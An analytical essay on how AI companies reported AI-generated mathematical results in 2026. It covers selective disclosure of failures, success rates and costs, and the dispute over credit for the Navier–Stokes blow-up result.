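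Outsiders can make a larger mistake if they never see a company's strongest model. Epoch AI tested five models on its Erdős problems, and only the pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved any. Without access to that model, Epoch AI would have reported no solutions, and many readers would have concluded that AI couldn't yet solve such problems.

Some of the four models that scored zero may still have some chance of solving these problems. A model with a 3% chance of solving each of the 68 problems would fail them all about one time in eight, since 0.97⁶⁸ is roughly 0.13.

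The rules of a test can also hide ability. Epoch AI gives a model no credit for showing that a conjecture would imply a famous unsolved one, although mathematicians would often regard this as a definitive result about the conjecture. Small budgets have a similar effect. In *OEIS Open*, the share of conjectures solved rose by roughly ten percentage points with each tenfold increase in spending and hadn't clearly levelled off at the highest budget.

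There is no reason to expect the errors from hidden failures and hidden successes to cancel out. They can also affect different judgements, so a reader may overestimate how often this year's public models succeed while underestimating what the best internal model can do.

### Publication bias in science

The clearest evidence of what happens when journals prefer positive results comes from Registered Reports, a format in which a journal decides whether to publish a study before anyone knows the results. A positive result is one that supports the hypothesis being tested. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 standard papers, using the first hypothesis in each. That hypothesis was supported in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

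Selective publication probably accounts for only part of the gap. Scheel and colleagues suggest that Registered Reports may reduce publication bias, false positives or both. Researchers may also choose the format for riskier ideas. O’Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, found a smaller gap in a larger comparison, which matched each of 170 Registered Reports from psychology, health and related fields with two standard papers. On average, the evidence at least partly supported 46% of the hypotheses in a Registered Report and 78% of those in a standard paper. *Preregistration in practice* describes two other comparisons, which looked more broadly at studies with plans registered in advance. In one, 64% of the results in these studies were positive, against 79% in the others. In the second, the shares were 48% and 66%. All four comparisons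 found a lower share of positive results in the registered studies, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which papers the researchers compared.

Researchers can measure selective publication more directly in medicine, because they can sometimes trace trials that never reached a journal. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98% of positive antidepressant trials were published but only 48% of negative ones. At those rates, if 50 of a hypothetical 100 trials were positive, journals would publish 49 positive trials and 24 negative ones. A reader of the journals would think that about two-thirds of the trials had succeeded, when only half had.

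Researchers also filter their results before journals do. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a study of social science experiments in which researchers never wrote up roughly two-thirds of the null results. Lee also describes McGreivy and Hakim's review of 82 articles on using machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. In 93% of the articles, the researchers claimed to have beaten standard methods, and 79% of those claims relied on weak comparisons.

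None of these figures can be used to correct an AI company's success rate. Journals publish some negative results, whereas a list of solved problems contains none by design, so the selection could easily be stronger than in journals. Unpublished failures also matter differently in medicine. If a drug company publishes one successful trial and hides nine failed ones, the success may well be a fluke and the drug may not work, whereas a theorem that an AI company has proved is true however many failed attempts the company hides.

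### What one checked proof settles

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) spells out the claim that AI can do research mathematics: some AI tools will accomplish some research tasks in some fields, at some expense, with some human supervision and some success rate. Each "some" is unspecified, and people who argue about whether AI can do mathematics often have different specifics in mind.

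One checked proof is enough to establish the weakest claim, that some model can solve some open problem, however many other attempts failed. Such a proof is unusually reliable if a computer has checked it. Kamitani and Shirakawa, who are generally suspicious of convincing AI output, accept that a sound proof checker never passes an invalid proof of the formal statement.

The same proof is little help in judging reliability, because the steady and scattered models can both produce it. It also doesn't show how much a proof typically costs. If a model solved one problem in 50 and each attempt cost $300, the company could truthfully say that the proof cost $300, but another would cost about $15,000 on average.

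Breadth is harder to judge, even from a long list. Seven of the 68 problems that Bloom chose for Epoch AI concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. *FrontierMath Erdős* says that one new insight might settle all seven, although this would be surprising. A company could then announce seven solved problems that were little better evidence of the model's range than one would be. To judge breadth, a reader needs to know how different the proofs are and which other areas the model tried without success.

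## What the companies announced and what they said about failures

OpenAI announced mathematical results four times between 1 August and 6 October 2026, and it disclosed different things about its failures each time. In the first announcement, it did not say how many problems it had tried. In the second, it described the problems it had tried in a phrase. In the third, it gave the number of successes, and in the fourth, it said it had tried about 4,000 problems. A reader judging the model from any of these announcements would want to know how OpenAI chose the problems, how many it tried, what the attempts cost and how much people helped.

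### Ten results on 1 August

The August results came from an internal version of Astra, then OpenAI's next major model. The reasons OpenAI gave for their importance, such as a decade without progress, explain why it would show a result once the model had produced it, but readers can't tell from them which problems OpenAI gave the model. OpenAI also called the results "a selection", so Astra may have solved other problems that the company chose not to show or had not shown yet.

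OpenAI said more about what people did. The model produced the mathematical arguments, people turned them into manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote a formal proof of each result in Lean. OpenAI also published the model's narration of its thinking for every result. OpenAI argued that claiming human authorship of a proof that an AI system generated entirely would misrepresent how the result came about. It didn't say how many prompts each result needed or who decided whether to try a problem again.

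The tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at the price OpenAI charged for its Sol model. (Tokens are the fragments of text that companies use to price a model's work.) When Willison asked about the failures, he took this as the price of each result, but OpenAI gave it as the total, which works out to about $200 per result. The figure presumably leaves out failed attempts, since it covers only the tokens needed to find these solutions.

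The only figure for the number of problems OpenAI attempted is hearsay. On 23 August, a post on the blog of the number theorist Frank Calegari contained a rumour, described as "word on the math streets of SF", that OpenAI had tried something like 500 problems to get its ten solutions. theHigherGeometer (2026) repeated the rumour on Mastodon and calculated a success rate of about 2%. If the rumour is right, the actual rate could be higher, because OpenAI may not have announced every success.

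The rumour would also change the cost per announced result. If OpenAI made 500 attempts at $200 each, it spent about $100,000, or $10,000 per announced result. Epoch AI paid a similar amount per solution when it tested a pre-release version of Astra on Bloom's Erdős problems. This makes the rumour only a little more believable, because Epoch AI used other problems and set its own spending limit.

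Even if OpenAI had published the number of attempts, a success rate for the August list would depend on how its ten results were counted. Three of them, on sphere packing, codes and arithmetic circuits, are improved bounds, which narrow down an unknown quantity without determining it. Another resolves two conjectures about graphs, which Bloom's site lists separately as Erdős problems 146 and 180.

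The list also doesn't show how much better Astra was than earlier models. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi wrote that it was unclear how big a jump Astra was over Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. OpenAI may have built a much stronger model, or it may have tried a strong model on more problems than anyone had before. Running Sol on the same problems with the same budget would have helped show which.

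Five weeks later, in September, OpenAI made the same kind of claim when it released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) opened with the company's statement that the model had generated new results on longstanding open problems. The fields it listed, from high-dimensional geometry to lattice cryptography, match those of the August results. Potential buyers would have wanted to know how often the released version could produce such results.

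### The charge of research misconduct

Within days of the August announcement, mathematicians complained about how OpenAI had presented two of the results. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported the more serious complaint, made by Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University about the sphere-packing result. That result improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in spaces of very many dimensions. Miller said that the proof depends on an argument he and a collaborator first published in 2016, and that OpenAI's paper presented it as new. He accused the company of ignoring earlier work "in a deliberate way" and said that this "points to research misconduct".

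The other complaint concerned the proof that some groups are not sofic, which roughly means that simpler groups cannot approximate them. Fournier-Facio and some of his colleagues traced the key step to ideas in two papers, from 2016 and 2019. He objected mainly to the press release rather than the paper.

OpenAI's spokesperson told the magazine that the company planned small updates to the paper that week, "consistent with standard academic practice". OpenAI also dropped its claim that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. In the revised text, which the website Human Progress reproduces, each result "resolves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing open problem". The new wording also describes the three improved bounds more fairly.

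Miller is well placed to recognise his own argument, but he also has a stake in the credit for it. If OpenAI's paper used the argument without citing him, that is a fault by the ordinary standards of mathematics. His charge that this was deliberate is harder to support. He infers it from what he sees as a systematic pattern, and the article contains no evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew. A model trained on the mathematical literature can reproduce a published argument without naming its source, and the people preparing the manuscript may not recognise it. That would be careless, and a company that publishes proofs in ten specialised fields at once should expect it.

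Lean has checked the proofs, so the theorems are true, but the earlier papers affect how we should judge the model. A weak model would probably have very little chance of solving a problem that had resisted all progress for a decade. If recent papers supplied most of what the proof needed, a weaker model might have solved it too, so the success is less impressive than OpenAI's first wording suggested. It is still impressive, because specialists had had both soficity papers for about seven years without combining them this way. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the later paper, called the new argument "creative and at the same time elementary". Even a company that published every attempt could exaggerate its model's ability like this, by describing the solved problems as harder than they were.

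### September: a famous problem, then more than 100 others

On 8 September OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. This time it described the problems it had attempted. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company as saying it had launched an effort to try the model on all the open Millennium Prize Problems and "a few other high-impact problems". Six of the seven prize problems were still open, so OpenAI tried at least six extremely hard problems and announced a solution to one. A single success on so few problems, and such hard ones, is very strong evidence of ability. According to TechSpot, the company spent millions of dollars on computing for the project.

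Two weeks later OpenAI made a much broader claim with far less evidence. It wrote in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, a notice dated 21 September, that the same model had now resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems across most areas of mathematics. It had begun training that model on 28 August, and it said the pace had surprised its own mathematicians. The proofs appeared 15 days after the notice. Until then outsiders couldn't check the claim, and anyone working on a long-standing problem had to wonder whether OpenAI had already solved it.

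OpenAI explained the delay by saying it was discussing how best to inform mathematicians so that the field could prepare. It had approached several mathematicians about setting up an external board, but they formed an independent group instead. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence has nine unpaid members, and its immediate task was to advise OpenAI on releasing these results. Announcing the results before the proofs were ready established OpenAI's claim to them, but it at least told mathematicians that something was coming.

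TechSpot reported that the model kept producing proofs in private while researchers argued about the Navier–Stokes result. The manuscript of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", the most celebrated result in the October release, is dated 30 September, nine days after the notice. Another major manuscript is dated the day of the release. These may be the dates of final drafts rather than of discovery, but they suggest that outside experts had little time to examine some of the most important proofs before publication.

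### October: 372 result families from about 4,000 problems

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 result families, and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. Slashdot summarised the company's claim as 372 results that "either resolve or make substantial progress on" open problems. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The remaining 10% are presumably other kinds of progress. The success rate therefore depends on whether partial results count.

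| What counts as a success | Result families | Share of 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution or a solution in special cases | about 335 | 8.4% |
| A full solution only | about 234 | 5.9% |

The strictest rate suits someone who wants to know how often the model answers the question it was given, but it can leave out very good mathematics. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced. All the zeros still in question lie in a vertical strip, and the Riemann hypothesis places them on its centre line. OpenAI's 199-page proof shows that none lies in the outer eighth of the strip on either side, whereas earlier mathematicians had excluded only regions along the edges that keep narrowing. The result is partial if the problem on OpenAI's list was the Riemann hypothesis, but it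 is a complete solution if the problem was to exclude zeros from a strip of some fixed width.

All three rates also divide the number of families of related manuscripts by the number of problems. If a family contains solutions to several of the 4,000 problems, as one of the August results covered two Erdős problems, then the model solved more than 9.3% of them. Dividing the number of manuscripts by the number of problems would give 18%, but this is a worse estimate because a family can contain several manuscripts about a single problem. The true rate is also higher if OpenAI held back successes that are not among the 372 families, for instance because nobody had finished checking them.

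Some of the results also depend on each other. One proof shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no such algorithm exists for whole-number solutions, but the question for fractions was still open. Leech and colleagues note that this proof relies on two other new results from the same release, and that four other papers in the release cite the quasi-Riemann proof. A model that makes one breakthrough can therefore produce several results from it, and a mistake in one manuscript can invalidate others.

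### How OpenAI selected the problems

In its post about the October release, OpenAI didn't explain how it had chosen the 4,000 problems. It referred readers to a public repository for statistics on the attempted problems and details of how it had obtained the results. The repository's account of the methods mainly covers the standard procedure of one agent and one prompt. The quasi-Riemann proof, which most impressed the public, was an exception to that procedure, so it is the weakest evidence of what the procedure can do.

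The number of problems also doesn't show how many runs OpenAI made. "One agent, one prompt" describes how a successful proof was produced, but the same prompt could have failed several times first. If OpenAI ran the model once on each problem, 9.3% is close to the model's pass@1. If it ran the model ten times on each, 9.3% estimates pass@10, and the chance of success on a single try could be much lower.

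Leech and colleagues call the 4,000 "major open problems". They also compared the results with an AI-ranked list of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, and found that the release contained apparent proofs for 90 of them. If all 500 were among the 4,000, the model had some success on 18% of the top problems and about 8% of the rest. We would expect the opposite if it had mostly succeeded on obscure and easy questions. The comparison is limited evidence, because important problems aren't always difficult, and AI models may be poor at ranking problems by either measure. But it counts against the suspicion that OpenAI filled its list with trivial problems to raise the total.

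The mix of results is also reassuring. Only 78 of the 372 (21%) are counterexamples, and most of the others are general proofs. A computer can sometimes find a counterexample by searching through a huge number of candidates, so a release made up mostly of counterexamples might have reflected computing power more than mathematical argument.

### Cost, checking and corrections

Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that the three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking behind the average October result would cost between $100 and $1,000. As in August, this leaves out the failed attempts. There were nearly 11 attempts for each result and about 17 for each full solution. If failed attempts used as much computing as successful ones, each result took 32 hours on average and cost between $1,100 and $11,000. Failed attempts could easily have cost more than successful ones, because a model can stop when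 it finds a proof but may otherwise continue until it reaches its limit.

Many reports gave 42% as the share of results with complete formal proofs. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which relays an article in The Verge, traces this figure to OpenAI's statement that it had formalised 300 top-line results, out of 719 manuscripts. The 42% is therefore a share of manuscripts, and the share of result families could be quite different. If each of the 300 results belonged to a different family, about 81% of the families would have a formal proof of a main result.

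Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that all the Lean statements in the release match the original problems. The quasi-Riemann proof is one of the least likely to have a mismatch, because its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function. Someone outside OpenAI has also repeated the check.

The denominator of 719 excludes three withdrawn manuscripts. Signal Desk reports that all three were withdrawn because of a sign error. Another 14 were repaired, which brings the number affected in the first four days to 17, or 2.4% of the total. The final share may well be higher, since experts had hardly begun reading, but errors would have to be far more common to change the success rate much. Even if each withdrawn manuscript were the only one in its family, the rate would fall only from 9.3% to 9.2%. OpenAI keeps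 a public history of the changes, so outsiders can follow the corrections, which they can't do for results that a company withholds.

The ten results that came with prompts also came with summaries of the model's reasoning. These summaries may help readers understand those ten proofs, but ten cases out of 372 may not be typical.

Compared with August, OpenAI published much more about the whole collection and much less about the average result.

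| | 1 August | 6 October |
|---|---|---|
| Results announced | 10 | 372 result families in 722 manuscripts |
| Problems tried | Not stated | About 4,000 |
| Stated cost | Roughly $2,000 for all ten | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result, on average |
| Complete formal proofs | All ten | 300 top-line results, from 719 manuscripts |
| Account of the model's reasoning | All ten | Ten |

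Part of the difference is due to scale, since preparing 372 careful accounts takes longer than preparing ten. But if nearly every result came from a single prompt, OpenAI could have published the prompts with little work. It may have withheld them to keep its methods from competitors, or because it thought near-identical prompts would interest nobody.

### The earlier rate of 45%

Leech and colleagues call 372 out of 4,000 "insanely impressive", but note that this is well below the 45% rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement. They take the 45% from a social media post by the mathematician Elliot Glazer. The figure most likely comes from a chart in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which compares Astra with the new internal model on open mathematical problems. OpenAI linked to the same chart in its notice of 21 September as evidence of the model's pace.

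*OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026), a short report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, describes the chart as showing results on a selected set of open problems. The internal model's pass rate peaked at nearly 48%, about three times Astra's best. People may have got 45% and 48% by reading slightly different points off the same curve, although nobody involved has confirmed this.

If that is the source, the rate could fall from 45% to 9.3% without the model having got worse or either figure being false. The chart covers a selected set, and the higher figure is a peak, perhaps reached with the largest amount of computing. Suppose the set had contained 100 problems, all of them also among the 4,000. The model could have solved 48 of these and 324 (about 8%) of the other 3,900. Both published rates would then be correct. A company could get such a set by choosing problems that seemed within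 reach, or that earlier models had nearly solved.

Astra's figures vary just as widely. A third of 48% is 16%, but Astra solved two of Bloom's 68 Erdős problems, or 3%, in Epoch AI's benchmark run. If it had a 16% chance on each problem, the probability of solving two or fewer would be less than one in a thousand. So either Bloom's problems must have been harder for the model than those on OpenAI's chart, or Epoch AI must have used a much weaker version and a much smaller budget. The rumour about August also fits badly with 16%, which would have meant about 80 successes in 500 attempts. Either OpenAI tried harder problems than those on the chart, or it kept back most of its successes, or the rumour is wrong.

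OpenAI's total implies that its model solves roughly one in eleven of the open problems it tries. Someone who heard in September that the model could solve nearly half of a set of open problems, and in October that it had solved hundreds, could easily have concluded that it solves about half of those it tries.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has disclosed costs and prompts in at least one case. In late July 2026 it announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found weaknesses in cryptographic systems, and Willison reports that the company spent $100,000 on tokens. One prompt included the line "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit". The word "again" shows that a person was steering the work and had already given this instruction. The $100,000 isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's $2,000, which covers only the cost of finding ten solutions. Anthropic's figure is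 the more useful of the two if it includes failed attempts.

In July an Anthropic model also produced the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. It consists of explicit polynomials, so anyone with a computer algebra program can check it without trusting the company. Like any single success, it doesn't show how many other conjectures the model had tried to refute.

In August Anthropic announced partial progress towards the Riemann hypothesis. 杨 (2026) reported in *OpenAI 宣布用 AI 模型 88 小时攻克了千禧年大奖难题*, for the Chinese news site DoNews, that an unreleased Claude research model had raised the proportion of zeros known to lie on the centre line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. The hypothesis is that the proportion is 100%. Anthropic had good reason to publish this incomplete attempt because the improvement was a major result in its own right, whereas most failed attempts produce nothing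 comparable. But the announcement also revealed to rivals which problem the company was working on.

The full proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, and the August result implies that it wasn't the first attempt. The number of attempts and the amount of help matter here mainly for deciding how much of the achievement belongs to the model. Alpöge, an accomplished mathematician, worked with Claude, whereas OpenAI attributes almost all of its October results to an agent with one prompt. Even if both companies described their methods perfectly, the Riemann proof would show what a model can do with an expert's help, rather than mostly alone as in OpenAI's results.

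Google DeepMind's Aletheia team published a count at every stage of the project, which answers most of the four questions better than any of these announcements does. The team also made the system's prompts and outputs public. The number of problems the mathematicians tried with AlphaEvolve is also public, and DeepMind again gave the number of attempts for a later run on 353 Erdős statements.

This may have as much to do with the occasion as with the company. DeepMind's counts appeared in research papers, where readers expect a description of the method, while OpenAI's August results reached most people through a company post. OpenAI was just as open in February, when it shared its attempts at all ten problems in the public First Proof challenge. Aletheia produced only five new solutions from 700 problems, and most of the paper's interest lay in what had happened to the other 695, whereas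 a company that has proved a famous conjecture can attract readers without listing its failures.

A count from one project can't be used to work out how many problems the next one tried. For example, readers can't tell from the 700 problems that Aletheia tried how many DeepMind's newer systems tried before the company published its number theory papers in December 2026.

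## Results obtained by outsiders, and why they may stay unannounced

Many people outside the AI companies now do mathematics with AI models, and some of them keep their results to themselves, either for a few weeks or permanently. Nobody knows how many do, because a withheld result becomes known only if its finder later publishes it or somebody leaks it. The known cases help to explain why people withhold results, but they are nearly useless for estimating how often this happens.

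Although nobody owns a theorem, people do own manuscripts and test questions, and a contract can determine who may discuss them. The rules differ for four kinds of third party.

| Third party | What it owns | Who may announce | What the outsider gains by waiting | What the company gains by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User of a public model | The manuscript and usually the model's output | The user | Time to check, write up and extend the result | Little, since it may not know of the result |
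| Mathematician with early access | Whatever the agreement allows | Whoever the agreement names | Continued access, and time to understand the proof | Secrecy about an unreleased model |
| Paid or funded evaluator | Its report, but not always the test | The evaluator, within the contract's limits | Continued funding and access | Time to remove trade secrets |
| Competition organiser | The problems and the marking scheme | The company announces its score, and the organiser can certify it | Attention for the human contestants | An official certificate |

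Some of these entries are inferences from what each side wants, because few of the contracts are public.

### Users of public models

OpenAI's terms of use of December 2024 gave users ownership of what the model wrote for them, so a user with a new proof could publish it without asking the company, or never mention it to anyone. In May 2026, mathematicians began posting many papers that they described as generated by AI and verified by humans.

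A user may hold back a proof because it can arrive long before anybody understands it. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* sets out a norm that authors should understand their paper's argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. A user who receives 100 pages of unfamiliar mathematics can't meet that norm for weeks or months, even if Lean has accepted every line.

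Users may also expect little credit. In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss research in the age of AI. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that mathematicians stop placing primary value on the first demonstration of a result, particularly when AI tools can produce the argument with relatively little work. If departments took this advice, a user who got a proof from a single prompt would gain less by announcing it. The report also recommends crediting people who turn a checked AI proof into readable mathematics, which would give that user more reason to finish the write-up. Woit's *A Modest Proposal* (2026) likewise suggests that decisions about what is publishable could treat results from a prompt such as "solve problem X" differently from original human work. These are only proposals,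 and they don't show that journals already mark down papers for using AI, although an author might fear it.

An author with that fear can also publish the theorem without mentioning the model. In *AI and Mathematical Research*, Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026) call for authors to disclose any AI use that matters to the substance or method of a paper. When an author doesn't, the theorem becomes public but nobody counts it as an AI result, so estimates of what AI can do come out too low, just as they would if the author had published nothing.

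The company often can't correct the count, because it may never learn that a customer has proved something. It could look for proofs in customers' conversations, but those conversations contain unpublished research, and few mathematicians would keep using a model whose maker announced their theorems. Alfes and colleagues want institutions to insist that a provider use such material only to deliver the service, unless the researcher has explicitly agreed to other uses.

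Credit could be another obstacle to announcing outsiders' results. A commenter on Woit's post, signing as Deane, argued that OpenAI doesn't publish its prompts because it wants to present its model as needing no human guidance. This is a critic's guess about motives, and OpenAI did offer to show prompts to the mathematicians in the Navier–Stokes dispute. A customer's success also has some advertising value that an internal model's success lacks, because other customers can buy the same tool.

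### The Navier–Stokes episode

The fullest record of outsiders holding back a result comes from September 2026. The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether a fluid flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up. Under the official wording, a solver may apply a smooth outside force to the fluid. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, had shown by 2023 that a version of the simpler Euler equations, which ignore viscosity, blows up under a rough force. They had not shown this for a smooth force.

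Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge of Anthropic spent about a year on this. Buckmaster describes it as a personal collaboration with no agreement involving either employer. They used several models, including Anthropic's Claude, and put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. On 15 August they obtained a blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force, and by 22 August they had a version that Lean accepted.

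They still kept quiet, because they wanted to spend weeks making the proof readable. Buckmaster called the first AI-generated proof that Alpöge sent him the most horrendous he had ever read. They also decided against rushing out a Lean certificate with an unpolished paper, since Buckmaster felt strongly that readers should first see a mathematical argument presented in the normal way.

OpenAI says that on 1 September its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. They set a new internal model, which they had been training for four days, to work on all the open prize problems. The rumours were wrong, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a related problem and not a prize problem. OpenAI says it realised only later that the rumours were about them.

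OpenAI gave different versions of each problem to different groups of AI agents. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth and others tried to find a blow-up. The company also set some "easier" problems, and about 100 agents took about 50 hours to find a blow-up for the Euler equations with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler solution and passed useful ideas between groups. On 5 September, 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof with a smooth force. Checking it in Lean took another 17 hours.

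Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* gives a higher figure from the company's news conference, but that figure, $15 million, is what a customer would have paid for a similar effort. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion of the 300 billion output tokens that the agents produced across all the problems, so more than half of the output seems to have gone to other problems.

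Buckmaster heard a version of the rumour too. On 3 September he wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI that he and Alpöge had work they were confident in and would post soon. The mathematician replied that details would help the two sides avoid competing, and offered computing time. On 6 September, after finishing its own proof, OpenAI spoke to Buckmaster twice. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's mathematical research, took part. Just before midnight on 7 September, Buckmaster posted three results and his account of the affair. OpenAI announced its proof about 12 hours later.

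Quanta Magazine reported that Buckmaster and Alpöge felt they had to publish sooner because word of their progress had reached OpenAI. Buckmaster apologised for the quality of the papers and wrote that one of them "can only be described as AI slop". The two withheld another result, a blow-up for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes, because they had not finished verifying it. Others learned of it because Buckmaster mentioned it in his statement as a sign of a possible route to a blow-up for the Euler equations without a force.

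### What OpenAI knew about the unpublished work

Buckmaster became suspicious when he heard that OpenAI's proof used an outside force, because he knew of almost nobody else using that approach. He wrote that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used the pair's data and that he was not accusing anyone. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before publication.

The use of a force is weak evidence of a leak. The official problem statement includes versions with a smooth force, so a team that tried every version would have tried those anyway. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which presumably included the published papers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine found that both teams relied heavily on those papers. In the Euler case, the results differ because the pair used a force and OpenAI didn't. This is some evidence that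 they worked independently.

It is harder to judge whether the pair's drafts helped to train the model. Scientific American reported that they had thought their Codex prompts were private. OpenAI said in its announcement that it hadn't accessed specific user data to solve the problem. But it couldn't rule out, "while unlikely", that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. A day later it was much firmer. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes its statement to The New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the previous two months to have influenced the system in any way, including through training.

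Those two months include the breakthrough of 15 August, so the denial covers the most valuable material. It doesn't cover the earlier part of a year's work, and it mentions only Buckmaster's prompts. Live Science notes that nobody had made clear whether Buckmaster used Codex under an enterprise agreement or as an individual customer, which may determine whether OpenAI was allowed to train on his drafts.

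The origin of the rumour is also unclear. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company tried the problem because of "rumors on the internet" that Anthropic's models had solved a prize problem. Woit could find no such rumour online before 4 September, three days after OpenAI says it began its attempt. He had heard that Alpöge told colleagues at Anthropic about the work and that the news then reached OpenAI, possibly with some information about the method. This is hearsay, and OpenAI could have heard a rumour privately without learning anything about the mathematics.

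The two sides disagree most about the calls on 6 September. Buckmaster says OpenAI proposed either that the pair publish their Euler result and OpenAI publish Navier–Stokes a day later, or that Buckmaster alone write the Navier–Stokes paper and acknowledge that OpenAI's model had solved the problem. He also says Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge to be removed as an author. Bubeck denies ever asking to remove Alpöge from his own work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. Bubeck says he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work.

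These accounts may differ less than they seem to, because Buckmaster's second proposal also concerned a paper about OpenAI's proof. Both men agree that Bubeck made a remark about Buckmaster ruining his career. Buckmaster took it as a threat. Bubeck apologised for the wording and says he withdrew the remark during the call.

They also differ on how much people contributed. In his first message to Alpöge, Bubeck described the proof as the work of a model with "very little human input". Buckmaster says he learned during the call that a whole team had been involved. OpenAI's published account partly supports both descriptions. Its staff chose the problems, moved the agents around and fed them results, but Bubeck says nobody on the team knew enough fluid dynamics to contribute meaningfully to the mathematics.

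Nobody independent has checked either side's account of the calls. But everyone agrees that a rumour was enough to start OpenAI's effort, which is the fact that matters most to a mathematician with an unpublished result.

### Why mathematicians may share less

Tao drew this lesson in a post on the day OpenAI announced its proof (reproduced in Willison, 2026). He warned that researchers may now have an incentive to stop "sharing any promising research directions with the broader community", which would reverse centuries of open science. He had already argued that AI was using up good open problems faster than people could replace them.

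By raising the risk of being overtaken, AI competition may bring finished results out sooner while making authors more secretive about unfinished ones. Suppose a proof takes 12 weeks to write up properly. If there is a 1% chance each week that somebody else publishes first, the risk over the 12 weeks is 11%. If a rumour raises the weekly chance to 10%, the risk is 72%. An author with a finished proof should then publish at once, however rough the paper, as Buckmaster and Alpöge did. An author with only a promising idea should tell nobody, because there is nothing yet to publish and a hint could be enough for a competitor.

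Mathematicians had this problem before AI. Peter Shor, commenting on Woit's post, recalled a researcher who mentioned a problem and a general approach to somebody at another university. Not much later, that person posted a paper with a similar result. Competitors can now respond faster and on a larger scale. Another commenter thought mathematicians would need to be as secretive as Andrew Wiles, who worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for seven years and told almost nobody.

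Institutions show a few signs of adjusting. Harvard CMSA suggests that, during the current transition, departments might accept research statements from job applicants that leave out the usual description of future plans. This would protect applicants' ideas, but the suggestion may equally reflect how quickly AI can make a research plan obsolete. Alfes and colleagues compare the danger of an AI provider using researchers' private material in its own research to front-running, in which a broker trades on advance knowledge of a client's order. They want binding barriers against such use, open to independent audit. These barriers might make people more willing to use commercial models on their best ideas, though they would not address rumours.

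### Mathematicians with early access

A company that lends an outsider an unreleased model can attach conditions, and the outsider wants to be invited back. The outsider therefore has a reason to let the company choose when to announce results, and perhaps to say little about failures. But the mathematicians who tried DeepMind's AlphaEvolve before the public could use it published their full count, including the failures.

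The line between insiders and outsiders can be blurred. Alpöge was an outsider to OpenAI but an employee of Anthropic, and Bubeck says that Alpöge and Buckmaster admitted using internal Anthropic models on their Euler proof. If so, Anthropic could presumably have insisted on approving the announcement, yet Buckmaster says the work was free of any institutional agreement. Bubeck also says he wanted to offer the pair OpenAI's internal model so that they could try to get from Euler to Navier–Stokes themselves, but didn't know how to give it to a competitor's employee. A mathematician's employer can therefore affect whether they get early access to a model.

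The advisory group that OpenAI consulted about its September results had a different kind of early access, to information about unpublished work. Martin Hairer, one of its members, wrote in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that the members had signed nothing limiting what they say in public or whom they consult, "besides the obvious confidentiality requirements". They were free to criticise, and a week later the group asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models altogether. But the confidentiality requirements presumably prevented members from revealing an unpublished proof, however important they thought it was.

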